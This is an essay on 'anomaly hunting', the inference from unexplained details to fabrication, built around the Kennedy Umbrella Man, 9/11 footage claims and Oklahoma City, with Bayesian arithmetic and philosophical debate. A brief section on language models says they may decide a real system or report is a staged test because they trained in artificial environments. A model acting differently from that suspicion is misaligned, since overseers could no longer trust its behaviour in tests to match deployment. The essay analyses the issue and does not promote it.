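# Anomaly hunting: treating unexplained details as evidence of fabrication, in people and in language models

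## What anomaly hunting is

Anomaly hunting is the habit of searching an event or document for unexplained details and taking them as signs that someone staged or forged it. It is most familiar from conspiracy theories about assassinations and terrorist attacks. It also matters for language models, because people now bring their suspicions to chatbots, and the models themselves must judge whether a news report, document or computer system is genuine.

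A favourite example among sceptical writers comes from the assassination of President John F. Kennedy in Dallas on 22 November 1963. Film and photographs of the motorcade show a man at the roadside holding an open black umbrella, close to the president's car, at about the moment the bullets struck. It had rained the night before, but the day was sunny and nobody else seems to have had an umbrella up. Josiah Thompson, a philosopher who later became a private detective, noticed the man while studying Abraham Zapruder's home movie of the motorcade frame by frame. According to *Umbrella Man* (Matzen, 2014), Thompson's 1967 book only pointed the man out and wondered why he was there. Some people decided that he was signalling to the gunmen, and others that the umbrella was a weapon. Robert Cutler, a critic of the official investigation, drew and copyrighted a diagram of umbrellas fitted with a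 rocket and with a flechette, a small metal dart.

In July 1978 a House of Representatives committee reinvestigating the killing published the pictures and asked the public for information. The man was Louie Steven Witt, whom Gentry (1978), reporting for the Associated Press, described as a mild-mannered warehouse manager. Witt saw his own picture in the newspaper and did nothing. A friend told the press, and the committee subpoenaed him. *Testimony of Louie Steven Witt* gives his explanation. Someone at work had mentioned that umbrellas were "a sore spot" with the Kennedy family, and Witt, a conservative, took his along at lunchtime to heckle the president. He disliked attention, so he walked to a part of the route with few people in it. He said he was still opening the umbrella when he heard what sounded like firecrackers, and it blocked his view of what followed. Then he sat down, stunned.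 The chairman feared people would speculate that the umbrella held a dart gun, so he had a staff member open it in the hearing room, where it flipped inside out and was empty.

Later retellings usually give the umbrella a neater meaning, as a reference to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who made concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Chamberlain often carried an umbrella, and Kennedy's father, then ambassador in London, had supported him. Witt knew this history only in outline. When a congressman asked whether he had expected Kennedy to be sensitive about appeasement, he answered, "Not the appeasement thing." He brought the umbrella because he had heard that umbrellas annoyed the family.

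Witt's testimony also contained unexplained details that anyone still hunting for anomalies could have used. He conceded that he might have brought the wrong umbrella to Washington, though he doubted it. He remembered the people around him standing or sitting at different distances than the photographs show. He could not identify the man who had sat beside him, whom some theorists took for a Cuban with a two-way radio. One congressman thought Witt looked like "a very cool cat" in the pictures, while another thought his jaw was "a little too low to look cool".

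### The steps of the inference

In this report, an *anomaly* is a detail that the official account of an event leaves unexplained or seems to contradict. The *official account* is the explanation that the relevant authorities give or that most experts accept, whether or not it is true. For the Kennedy killing, this usually means the finding of the Warren Commission, the first government inquiry, that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. But official bodies can disagree. The House committee that heard Witt concluded from a police sound recording that there had been a conspiracy, and the National Academy of Sciences later found the recording inconclusive, as Smithsonian magazine's *What Does the Zapruder Film Really Tell Us?* recounts. The *fabrication hypothesis* is the claim that someone staged, forged or simulated an event, document or environment. For Dallas, it is the claim that a hidden team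 arranged the killing and its cover story. Some books also claim that the Zapruder film is a forgery.

The inference from anomaly to fabrication runs in five steps:

1. Someone picks an event, usually a shocking and heavily recorded one.
2. They search the record for details that have no ready explanation.
3. They judge each detail improbable if the official account is true.
4. They conclude that the account is a fabrication.
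5. They read any evidence against this conclusion as part of the fabrication.

Anomaly hunting has no rule for when to stop searching and no test for what counts as an anomaly. The neurologist Steven Novella writes in NeuroLogica Blog's *Anomaly Hunting and the Umbrella Man* (2014) that the working criterion is simply "it seems weird to me". A large enough record will always contain something that meets it. Thompson came to the same view, drawing on the novelist John Updike, who had written about the umbrella in 1967. Thompson said that if you put any event under a microscope, "a whole dimension of completely weird, incredible things" appears. While researching the 1942 air crash that killed the actress Carole Lombard, Matzen found that the FBI's files on it contained reports of unidentified lights along the flight path on the preceding nights. He thought this was bizarre, but he does not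 believe that the lights had anything to do with the crash.

A hunter would have gone on to the third step, which depends on a premise that people rarely state. NeuroLogica Blog's *More 9-11 Anomaly Hunting* (2014) spells it out: if there were no cover-up, there would be no anomalies. The post discusses a YouTube video about the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose maker noticed that the wing of one airliner seems to pass behind a building that stands in the background. He called this a "layering error" and concluded that the footage was computer-generated. Novella's explanation is that the wing and the shaded side of the building are almost the same colour, so the camera could not separate them; against the sunlit side of the same building, the wing is plainly in front. A related premise turns up in arguments that explosives brought down the towers. NeuroLogica Blog's *911 Conspiracy Theories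 Persist* (2024) describes it as the demand that experts explain a unique event to any level of detail one cares to ask for, from whatever evidence happens to survive. At the extreme, the official account gets no chance at all. Fetzer, in *Thinking About "Conspiracy Theories"*, assigns the alternatives to controlled demolition likelihoods "from zero to null", on the ground that they are physically impossible. (What an improbable detail can really prove depends on how probable it is under both hypotheses, and the hunter typically looks at only one.)

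Even if the detail is a real problem for the official account, it does not follow that the hunter's own theory is right. According to another post on NeuroLogica Blog, an anomaly can at best expose a weakness in the current theory, and a rival earns support only by resolving the anomaly and then making predictions that come true. The poisoned-dart theory did not meet this standard. The film-maker Alex Cox, who defended it in a video, showed a diagram of a weaponised umbrella but, as Smithsonian magazine notes, gave no evidence that anyone had fired one that day or found a dart in Kennedy's body.

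Cox was replying to a short 2011 film in which the documentary maker Errol Morris interviewed Thompson about Witt. He suggested that Witt was "up to something", perhaps sent to deceive the committee, and that Morris and Thompson had become accomplices in the cover-up, knowingly or not. Baker (2011), in *JFK Umbrella Man*, gave two reasons for rejecting Witt's story. He argued that only a very unusual boy of about fifteen would have had strong feelings about Chamberlain in 1938 and kept them for 25 years, and he reported a retired British history teacher's claim that nobody in Britain associated Chamberlain with an umbrella. Neither reason is good. Witt never claimed such feelings; he had picked up the idea at work. And Novella quotes a historical society's account of umbrella protests against Chamberlain in Britain, which the American far right copied in the 1950s and 1960s. Baker thought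 the umbrella was more likely a signal to the shooters. He added that the lack of serious interest from the press and the establishment showed that an umbrella would have been "not so bad a choice" for a plot.

This last step does the most damage. Someone who has made only the earlier mistakes can still ask the man with the umbrella and drop the theory when he answers. If they treat his answer as deception, nothing he could have told the committee would persuade them.

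### Similar errors, and ordinary doubt

Hunting for anomalies is also a legitimate statistical practice. A bank that screens card payments for fraud uses past data to work out what normal spending looks like, decides in advance how far a payment must depart from it to raise an alarm, and can measure how many of its alarms are false. An alarm then starts an enquiry. In *Plot holes in reality*, Poss contrasts this technical use of "anomaly" with a looser one that he finds in discussions of recent events, for instance among people who go through footage of the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk frame by frame. In these discussions, "anomaly" already means a trace of tampering, and people use the label to justify throwing out good evidence because it is imperfect.

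Scientists have a stricter standard for what counts as an anomaly. When Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's laws, astronomers rechecked their calculations and looked for unseen bodies that might be pulling on the planet. The orbit counted as a true anomaly only after those efforts had failed, and Einstein's theory of relativity eventually explained it. NeuroLogica Blog's *Anomaly Hunting* (2009) uses this example to distinguish the unexplained from the unexplainable, and accuses pseudoscientists of confusing the two.

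According to the same post, anomaly hunting involves a familiar fallacy, the argument from ignorance. An example is concluding that a light in the sky is an alien spacecraft because nobody knows what it is. A single unexplained detail is enough for this mistake, but an anomaly hunter deliberately looks for such details and can find more by continuing to search.

Anomaly hunting differs from seeing patterns in noise, although the two often occur together. Shermer and Linse use the word "patternicity" for the tendency to connect random events into meaningful patterns. Someone who sees a gunman in the blur of an enlarged photograph has misperceived the evidence. The people who built theories on the umbrella correctly saw that it was open on a dry day, a few steps from the car, but they drew the wrong conclusions from it.

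Anomaly hunting is harder to distinguish from ordinary doubt, since both begin with noticing something odd. Gentry reports that the umbrella theory was the oddest of those before the committee, which still did not dismiss it, because many wild-looking spy stories had turned out to be true. The committee asked a question that could be answered, found the one person who could answer it, checked the umbrella, and accepted the result. In a passage from Morris's film quoted in SlashFilm's *Watch 'The Umbrella Man,' A Short By Errol Morris*, Thompson went further and advised forgetting any fact that seems to allow only a sinister reading, because you can never think up all the innocent explanations on your own. This seems right as advice to someone studying a photograph alone, but taken literally it would also stop auditors from catching thieves. Facts that an official account omits or that contradict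 it, which the philosopher Brian Keeley calls "errant data", do sometimes expose a real deception.

### The phrase in sceptical writing

In an older sense, "anomaly hunting" means collecting anomalies rather than drawing an inference from them. Shermer, in *A Residue of Anomalies*, connects the phrase with the followers of Charles Fort (1874–1932), an American who combed newspapers and scientific journals for reports of bizarre happenings. Skeptic's *The Rise of Conspiracies* credits Fort with inspiring many imitators and starting the modern movement by compiling such reports, which included talking dogs and rains of blood and frogs. Such a collection challenges science's claim to explain everything, without necessarily implying that anyone faked anything.

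People criticized this inference before it was called anomaly hunting. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in Scientific American's *Fahrenheit 2777* (2005) that conspiratorial thinking rests on the belief that "a handful of unexplained anomalies" can undermine a well-established theory. He did not use the term "anomaly hunting" there, but he had encountered the fifth step himself. An aspiring film-maker had told him that a missile, not an airliner, hit the Pentagon in 2001. When Shermer asked what had then happened to Flight 77 and its passengers, the man replied that government operatives had murdered them.

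In a 2009 post, Novella treated "anomaly hunting" as an already established term and noted that Richard Hoagland, one of the people he was criticizing, often used it to describe his own work. Hoagland looked for signs of alien construction in pictures from space probes, and preferred blurred ones. He championed a photograph of a "face" on Mars, and when sharper images showed a natural landform, he alleged a conspiracy at NASA. Novella came to use the phrase for the whole procedure of starting from a conclusion, gathering oddities and presenting them as proof.

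"Anomaly hunting" is still a term that opponents apply, mostly in polemics. Novella argues that anyone who looks for anomalies in a complex event will find some. His examples make this plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many an ordinary event contains. Calling a suspicion anomaly hunting also doesn't establish whether it is true, because the term describes a way of reasoning, and someone who reasons badly may still be right.

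### Language models

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, the *knowledge cutoff*, but people go on using the model long after that date. A true report of a recent event can therefore be an anomaly for the model, because it may contradict the training data. Many models can call a search tool, which fetches current web pages and adds them to the text the model is working from. This helps only if the model gives the new pages more weight than its older information.

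Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, known as the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers can often read it, and it can show which details led a model to call something fake, but it is not a complete record of what produced the answer.

Much of the later training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model often practises in artificial environments, such as an imitation of a company's file system or a web shop with invented customers, and developers test finished models in similar environments. So, unlike most people who study photographs of the Kennedy assassination, a model may have worked in many staged settings where an odd file name or an impossible date really was a sign of fabrication.

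Language models may strengthen anomaly hunting in the people who use them, and they may also reason this way themselves. Thompson warned about thinking alone, and a chatbot can supply the history of umbrella protests in seconds. But it can just as quickly supply ten more odd details about the motorcade, or agree that the first one looks suspicious. A model that encounters a detail that doesn't fit might itself check it, as the House committee did, or it might conclude that the news is false, the document is forged, or the computer system it is working in is a simulation.

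## How much an unexplained detail can prove

An unexplained detail can be evidence of fabrication. Under probability theory, how much it proves depends on how common fakes of that kind are, how probable the detail is if the event is fake, and how probable it is if the event is real. Anomaly hunters tend to underestimate how probable such details are in real events.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. If 1 in 1,000 events of some kind is a fake, the odds that any given one is a fake are 1 to 999. The rule is:

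*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of finding the evidence if the event is fake, divided by the probability of finding it if the event is real. A ratio above 1 makes fakery more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The starting odds come from the *base rate*, which is how often events of that kind are fake.

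Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is a fake, and a certain sign occurs in half of all fakes and in 1% of real events. The likelihood ratio is 50, so finding the sign turns odds of 1 to 999 into 50 to 999, a probability of fakery of about 4.8%. Among 100,000 events, 50 of the 100 fakes would have the sign, but so would 999 of the 99,900 real events. If 1 event in 10 were a fake, the same sign would make fakery about 85% probable.

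Someone who judges a hypothesis only by how well it fits what they see ignores the base rate. An extreme case is the Capgras delusion, in which a man believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. *When THUNCing Trumps Thinking* (Lewandowsky, Lloyd and Brophy, 2018) describes an account in which he considers only how well an impostor would explain what he perceives and disregards how extremely rare such impostors are. In *The Wrong Thinking in Conspiracy Theories*, Shea (2019) finds a milder form of this in conspiracy theories about recessions and disease outbreaks. A plan to cause a particular harm resembles that harm more closely than a mixture of ordinary causes does, so people judge the plan more likely, even though ordinary causes produce nearly all the harms in our lives.

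Philosophers disagree about the base rate of conspiracies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, M R. X. Dentith thinks people usually set it too low because they underestimate how often conspiracies have occurred. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, agrees that history is full of them, from the murder of Julius Caesar to the October Revolution. He also grants that someone who already believes the government staged earlier terrorist attacks may be rational to suspect the next one. But the base rate has to be for the kind of claim being judged. Caesar's murder is evidence that small groups sometimes plot in secret to kill a ruler, but it tells us very little about how often governments forge film of airliners.

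### Anomalies in true accounts

Even a true account can contain details that look odd. If the record of a real event contains 1,000 checkable details, each with an independent 1% chance of looking odd for some innocent reason, it will contain ten anomalies on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the chance of at least one is 99.996%. Even if every fabricated record contained an anomaly, the likelihood ratio for finding at least one would be only 1.00004. Finding one would therefore leave a 1 in 1,000 probability of fabrication practically unchanged.

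The earlier sign was much stronger evidence because the investigator had chosen it in advance and it might not have appeared. Its absence would have lowered the probability of fakery to about 1 in 2,000. Under Bayes' rule, if finding something would count in favour of a hypothesis, not finding it must count against that hypothesis. Someone who will accept any anomaly is almost certain to find one, and so learns almost nothing from finding it.

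The 1% figure is invented, but the argument doesn't depend much on it. If each detail had only a 0.1% chance of looking odd, a real event would still contain at least one anomaly 63% of the time, and the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.6. With 10,000 details instead of 1,000, an anomaly would again be almost certain. Boudry points out that better documentation of an event creates more opportunities to find anomalies, and that part of the 11 September attacks was shown on live television. More footage produces more anomalies without making fabrication more probable.

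Boudry applies the same reasoning to conspiracy theories themselves. Every major event now attracts them, whether or not there was a conspiracy, so the existence of a theory is almost no evidence of a conspiracy. Any specific evidence that the theory's supporters offer still needs its own likelihood ratio.

A hunter might answer that this anomaly is extraordinary, and ask what the chances were of a man with an open umbrella standing beside the president's car at that moment. NeuroLogica Blog calls this the *lottery fallacy*. If John Smith wins the lottery, the odds against his winning were hundreds of millions to one, but somebody was almost certain to win within a few weeks. For Dallas, according to the post, the question to ask is how probable it was that anything unusual would happen in any way connected with the assassination.

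The chance that a coincidence happens to a particular person can be far smaller than the chance that it happens to someone. When a woman won the New Jersey lottery twice, the *New York Times* put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion. In a passage quoted by Singal (2004), in *Coincidences*, the mathematicians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller called this the "correct answer to a not very relevant question". It is the chance that someone who buys exactly one ticket in each of two New Jersey lotteries wins both. But the woman had bought many tickets, as had millions of other people, and a double win by any of them would have been just as newsworthy. Stephen Samuels and George McCabe, two statisticians at Purdue University, calculated that a double winner somewhere in the United States within seven years was more likely than not. The chance was better than 1 in 30 even within four months, the time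 between the woman's two wins.

Diaconis and Mosteller called the general principle the law of truly large numbers: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." Something that happens to one person in a million each day will happen 250 times a day in a country of 250 million people, and close to 100,000 times a year. *The odds of that* quotes Diaconis: "The really unusual day would be one where nothing unusual happens." People remember and report these cases and forget the uneventful ones. The article describes a boy giving a eulogy for his mother at a memorial service when a sparrow landed on his head, just as he said the word "mother".

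Small groups produce many such coincidences. Shea imagines an office of ten people where two have heart attacks in the same month. This is weak evidence that the management poisoned the coffee to save on pensions, because proportions vary a great deal in small groups. If 200 people in an office of 1,000 had heart attacks in a month, the proportion would be the same, but something would be wrong. Even then, the investigator would need to compare poisoned coffee with other explanations.

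### Improbable details and the rival explanation

Keith Harris, a philosopher who otherwise defends conspiracy theorists against several standard criticisms, thinks they often reject an official account solely because it makes some detail very improbable. He calls this inference a fallacious, probabilistic extension of *modus tollens*. Ordinary modus tollens is a valid form of argument: if X is true then Y is true; Y is false; so X is false. In the probabilistic version, X makes Y only very probable, Y turns out to be false, and the conclusion is that X is probably false.

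This version is invalid. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* shows why with a pack of cards. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal pack is 1 in 52, but drawing it is no reason to conclude that the pack is probably abnormal. The argument is no better when the probabilities are far smaller. Sober imagines spinning a roulette wheel 3,800 times and getting double zero 100 times, which is exactly the average for a fair American wheel. The probability of that particular sequence of results is still less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Any theory that makes good predictions about a large number of separate events will make their exact combination extremely improbable. The same is true of the official account of an assassination, if it has to cover where every bystander stood and what each was carrying.

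Sober says even the biologist Richard Dawkins makes this kind of inference. Dawkins proposed rejecting any theory on which the probability of life arising on Earth was below 1 in 100 billion billion, roughly the number of planets in the universe. Sober replies that conditions may differ between planets, and Earth's chances may have been lower than average. A very low probability cannot refute a theory without something to compare it with.

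A detail can be improbable under the official account and still be evidence for it. Sober illustrates this with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A man owns two urns, the first with 2% white balls and the second with 0.0001%. His valet brings him one of them, and he draws a white ball. That was improbable even if the valet brought the first urn, but it is strong evidence that he did, because a white ball is 20,000 times more probable from the first urn than from the second.

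Sober concludes that evidence is always a matter of comparing hypotheses. Under his *law of likelihood*, a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under the first. It does not matter how small the two probabilities are. In an honest lottery, John Smith and the wife of the lottery's director have the same tiny chance of winning. But if the wife wins, suspicion is reasonable, because a rigged draw would be much more likely to pick her than John Smith.

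The exception is an account that makes a detail strictly impossible. If the detail nevertheless occurs, the account is false by modus tollens. Some arguments about anomalies start by claiming that a detail is impossible and then shift to the weaker claim that it is improbable. Sober points out that the biochemist Michael Behe, a supporter of intelligent design, does this on a single page, where he first says that evolution cannot build certain complex biochemical systems and then says only that the obstacles increase as the systems become more complex. Writers who call the official account of the collapse of the Twin Towers physically impossible are making the stronger claim, so they have to show that it is impossible, and a list of details that would be surprising if the account were true does not show that.

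If a detail is only improbable, we also need to ask how probable it would be if the event were fake. Sober's main complaint against intelligent design is that its supporters never answer the corresponding question about a designer. People who believe footage is forged have the same difficulty. To get a likelihood ratio for the airliner's misplaced wing, they would need to estimate how often forgers make that mistake and how often ordinary cameras produce the same effect. A competent forger would presumably check for obvious errors, so a very conspicuous one might even be less probable in a fake than in real footage.

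Many fabrication hypotheses are too vague for us to answer this question. Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, argues that a claim is testable only if it affects what we should expect to observe. The claim that somebody staged an event and slipped up somewhere barely changes what we should expect. If the conspirators made a single slip, which could equally well have affected any of the 1,000 details in the earlier example, the chance that a particular detail looks odd rises from 1% to about 1.1%, and the likelihood ratio is 1.1. A hypothesis compatible with every possible slip has to divide its probability among all of them. It can seem to explain the actual slip perfectly only because people fill in the specifics after seeing it.

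Vagueness also makes it hard to choose between suspects. Boudry cites a 2013 Gallup poll in which 61% of Americans said that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone. When the pollsters asked who else was responsible, 13% named the Mafia, 13% the federal government, 7% the CIA and 5% Cuba, while smaller groups named Lyndon Johnson, the Soviet Union, the Ku Klux Klan or the director of the FBI. Much of the errant data in the Kennedy case fits all of these suspects about equally well. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore close to 1, and more anomalies of the same sort won't help decide between them.

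Someone who believes in a conspiracy can take missing or contrary evidence as a sign of the conspirators' skill, since conspirators would try to hide their traces and plant false ones. Boudry accepts that this reasoning follows naturally from suspecting a conspiracy and is not a desperate excuse. But if an archive would be empty with or without a conspiracy, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the empty archive supports neither side. Adding helpers to the theory cannot make it more probable, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the claim that A and B both took part can never be more probable than the claim that A did.

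### Adding up many anomalies

A long list of anomalies can seem conclusive, even when each item is weak evidence, if the details that looked normal are left out. If each of ten independent anomalies is five times more probable in a fake than in a real event, correctly multiplying the ten ratios gives 9,765,625. Without counting any of the normal details, this raises the probability of fakery from 1 in 1,000 to 99.99%.

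In the record with 1,000 details, a ratio of 5 means that each detail has a 1% chance of looking odd if the event is real and a 5% chance if it is fake. A fake should then contain about fifty anomalies, but the hunter has found only ten. Each of the 990 normal details is slightly more likely in a real event, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Multiplying the ratios for all 1,000 details, not just the ten anomalies, gives odds of about 55 billion to 1 that the event is real.

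A ratio of 5 was probably too high anyway. A fake also has ordinary witnesses, clocks and cameras, so it will contain most of the oddities of a real event, plus any mistakes the forgers add. Suppose a real event of this kind produces ten anomalies on average and a fake produces twelve. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare, independent occurrences, gives the probability of each possible number of anomalies. For *n* anomalies, the likelihood ratio is 1.2ⁿ × e⁻², where e is about 2.718.

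| Anomalies found | Chance of this count if real | Chance if fake | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fakery, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.34 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.84 | 0.08% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 7.2% | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.19% | 0.97% | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 0.000017% | 0.00055% | 32 | 3.1% |

Ten anomalies are thus slight evidence that the event is real, and the count only begins to favour fakery at eleven. Twenty would be surprising for a real event but also for a fake, so the ratio is only 5.2 in favour of fakery. The averages of ten and twelve are again invented, and anyone who wants to argue from a long list would need real ones. To judge whether forty anomalies in the record of an assassination are many or few, someone would have to search equally hard through the records of comparable events that everyone accepts as real.

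These calculations also assume that anomalies occur independently, which they often don't. If a photographer's clock is an hour slow, all forty photographs on the camera will have impossible times. Treating them as forty separate 1% accidents gives a probability of 1 in 10⁸⁰, when only one accident has happened. The official account of the Kennedy assassination does not explain why some witnesses heard more than the three shots that Oswald supposedly fired. If an echo misled one witness, it could easily have misled others nearby, so ten such witnesses would not be ten independent pieces of evidence. Lottery wins may not be independent either. Scientific American describes a woman in Virginia who matched five of the six Powerball numbers twice on 7 April 2012. If she had played the same five numbers on two tickets, one lucky draw would account for both wins.

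In the Zenith Radio experiment on extrasensory perception, listeners mailed in guesses about a random sequence of playing cards, and far more of the guesses were correct than chance seemed to allow. The calculation assumed that each listener guessed at random. But people are bad at inventing random sequences and fall into habits, as Diaconis explains in a passage reproduced in *Statistics and ESP research* (2012). A more careful analysis that allowed for this found nothing surprising in the results. Diaconis adds that a "highly significant" result in such work shows only that a simple model of chance is wrong, and nobody had good reason to believe that model in a complicated, badly controlled experiment.

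How much a list of anomalies can prove also depends on how people compiled it. An anomaly hunter who reads until ten anomalies have turned up will end with ten whether the event is real or fake, provided the record is long enough. Readers need to know how many details the hunter read to find those ten, but lists of anomalies rarely include that number. The same problem arises when thousands of people examine the same footage and share only what looks suspicious. Readers see a dense cluster of anomalies because nobody posted the frames in which everything was normal. To judge the list, they need to know how large the search was and what rule the searchers used to decide what to include.

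### Investigators who search without a test

The best objection is that real investigators also look for oddities without a test fixed in advance. Much good detective work depends on such searches, since detectives don't enter a room with a complete list of what would count as suspicious. Many scientific discoveries also began with a result that nobody was looking for.

Dentith argues in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that historians leave out most of the record, because including it all would clutter the story and because they consider only part of it relevant. A Marxist historian and one who believes that great individuals drive history will select different parts. Scientists likewise set aside data they judge irrelevant to what they are studying. Dentith also holds that explanations in history are always "fuzzy around the edges", so every account leaves some data errant,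 and one that accounts for everything was probably fitted to the evidence afterwards. Pointing to errant data is therefore not a mistake that only conspiracy theorists make.

Dentith is right about this, but the point also undermines the usual argument from errant data. If every account leaves something unexplained, an unexplained detail in the official one is no reason to prefer a rival that has unexplained details of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends comparing what each account leaves unexplained. The official account of Kennedy's death does not explain reports of extra gunshots, while theories that the US government carried out the 11 September attacks do not easily explain the video in which Osama bin Laden claims responsibility.

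An unplanned search is a good way for a detective to find leads, but the oddity that suggested a theory cannot also serve as an independent test of it. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* similarly describes coincidences as signs that there may be an unknown cause. Lutz also allows that an untestable claim can help people develop testable ideas.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1 event in 1,000 is a fake. Suppose also that for each of the 1,000 details there is one possible plot that would make that detail look odd. If all the plots are equally probable, each has a chance of one in a million before the search begins. A detail is certain to look odd under its own plot and has a 1% chance of looking odd in a real event, so finding that it does multiplies the odds on that plot by 100, to about 1 in 10,000. A search of a real event finds ten odd details on average, each of which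 fits a different plot. The combined probability of those ten plots is still 1 in 1,000, so the search has ruled out the other 990 without making it any more likely that the event was faked.

That is still useful, because the investigator now knows where to look. Suppose one of the ten remaining plots would have required a payment to a particular person. A search of bank records would find such a payment half the time if the plot existed and once in 1,000 times if it didn't. Finding it multiplies the odds by 500 and raises the probability of the plot from 1 in 10,000 to about 5%. A second, independent finding of the same strength raises it to 96%. If the first search finds nothing, the probability falls by half. The investigator must decide which payment to look for before opening the records, because searching for any payment that looks strange would be anomaly hunting again.

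The philosopher Steve Clarke, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts Watergate with the theory that Elvis Presley's funeral was a sham. Journalists suspected that people around President Nixon were conspiring, and this led them to successful predictions about how those involved had behaved and would behave. The Elvis theory produced no confirmed predictions, for example about unusual behaviour by his relatives. Clarke thinks conspiracy theories in general are closer to the Elvis case. Another philosopher, Charles Pigden, objects that Clarke gives no evidence for that generalisation, and that historians accept many theories about conspiracies.

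## When an unexplained detail is good evidence of fabrication

After Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, was poisoned with the nerve agent VX and died, the North Korean government said he had had a heart attack and dismissed contrary reports as part of a conspiracy against the country. Dentith cites this as an example of a fact that contradicts an official account, which is normally reason enough to reject the account. One anomaly was enough here because murder would explain the VX in his body and a heart attack would not. The open umbrella in Dallas also looked sinister, but it did not contradict the official account.

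### Keeley on errant data

The modern philosophical debate about such cases largely goes back to *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999). Its main example is the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995, which killed 168 people. Just over an hour after the explosion, a state trooper stopped Timothy McVeigh for speeding in a car without licence plates, and arrested him for carrying a loaded pistol. A jury later convicted McVeigh of the bombing. Jim Keith, who wrote a book questioning the official account, listed eleven oddities in McVeigh's behaviour. For example, McVeigh had given a motel his real name, although he reportedly had false papers, and he let the trooper walk up to the car without shooting.

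Keeley divides errant data into two kinds. *Unaccounted-for data* are compatible with the official account but not explained by it. His examples are early news reports that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms, a federal agency with staff in Oklahoma City, had received a warning, and the claim that none of its employees were in the building. *Contradictory data* would conflict with the official account if they were true. Keeley puts the missing licence plates in this class because a man capable of organising the bombing would be unlikely to flee in a car that the police would want to stop. This contradiction is much weaker than nerve agent in a heart attack victim, because competent criminals do make stupid mistakes. The missing plates are at most improbable under the official account.

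According to one popular theory that explains all these details, the BATF was watching the bombers and meant to arrest them at the last moment, but it lost track of them and framed McVeigh, who was only marginally involved, to hide its failure. Keeley thinks conspiracy theories owe much of their appeal to how much they explain. Other things being equal, we prefer the theory that explains more, and a conspiracy theory can explain everything the official account does as well as the details it leaves unexplained.

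But some of the leftover details will be false. Witnesses misremember, and reporters and officials get things wrong in the first hours of a crisis and are slow to admit it later. Keeley, like Dentith, is therefore suspicious of a theory that fits all the available data. He also warns against expecting people to behave rationally. He doesn't object to pursuing errant data, as scientists do, but he does object to treating their mere existence as a serious problem for a theory.

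Keeley is more sympathetic to conspiracy theorists on another point. Critics often complain that no evidence could refute a conspiracy theory, because its believers treat contrary evidence as planted. Keeley replies that physicists can reasonably insist on refutable theories because nature doesn't try to mislead them. Neutrinos are hard to detect, but they don't try to avoid detection as conspirators do. President Nixon obstructed the investigation of Watergate, and Oliver North obstructed the investigation of the Iran-Contra affair, which involved secret arms deals with Iran and illegal funding for Nicaraguan rebels. An investigator who gave up at the first contrary evidence might have missed both conspiracies.

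According to Keeley, a conspiracy theory is undermined by the amount of distrust it requires as time passes and no good evidence for it appears. The Oklahoma City theory at first required only a few dishonest BATF agents and their superiors. When the FBI investigated and reported no BATF plot, the theory had to include the FBI too. It also had to assume that journalists had found the truth and kept quiet. Each addition makes the theory less credible. It also removes reasons for believing other things, since most of what anyone knows, such as that gold is an element, comes from other people. Keeley's extreme case is Holocaust denial. He quotes Robert Anton Wilson, who observed that a conspiracy able to deceive us about six million deaths could deceive us about anything, including whether the Second World War took place.

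He does not say how much distrust is too much. Watergate and Iran-Contra had all the features he lists as typical of unwarranted conspiracy theories, so he concludes that no definition can separate the good theories from the bad. He thinks we can only follow a theory over time and drop it when it needs "more skepticism than we can stomach". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections, from Steve Clarke and Lee Basham. Clarke thinks a believer can usually confine the distrust to particular people and issues. Basham thinks the argument is circular, because we can't decide how far to trust public institutions without already assuming something about how much conspiring goes on. Clarke's objection works for a small plot like Watergate, which people could believe in while trusting the newspapers that exposed it, but not for a theory that has already extended its distrust to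 the FBI and the press.

### Judging each theory or distrusting the class

Philosophers who think something is wrong with conspiracy theories in general are called *generalists*, and those who want to judge each one on its own evidence are called *particularists*. *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data* (Taylor and Buenting, 2010) introduced the terms. Most philosophers who write on the subject are particularists. One of them, Charles Pigden, counts the general suspicion of conspiracy theories among the "most dangerous and idiotic superstitions" in our political culture.

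Dentith, another particularist, argues that critics blame conspiracy theorists for practices that everyone shares. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, the British and American governments left out evidence against their claim that Iraq was still developing weapons of mass destruction, and asked the public to trust intelligence it could not see. Dentith treats the claim that someone planted evidence as a separate hypothesis that needs its own support, so refuting that claim doesn't refute the conspiracy theory. The rule is sensible and stricter than it may sound, because a theorist can no longer dismiss an awkward document just by pointing out that conspirators forge things.

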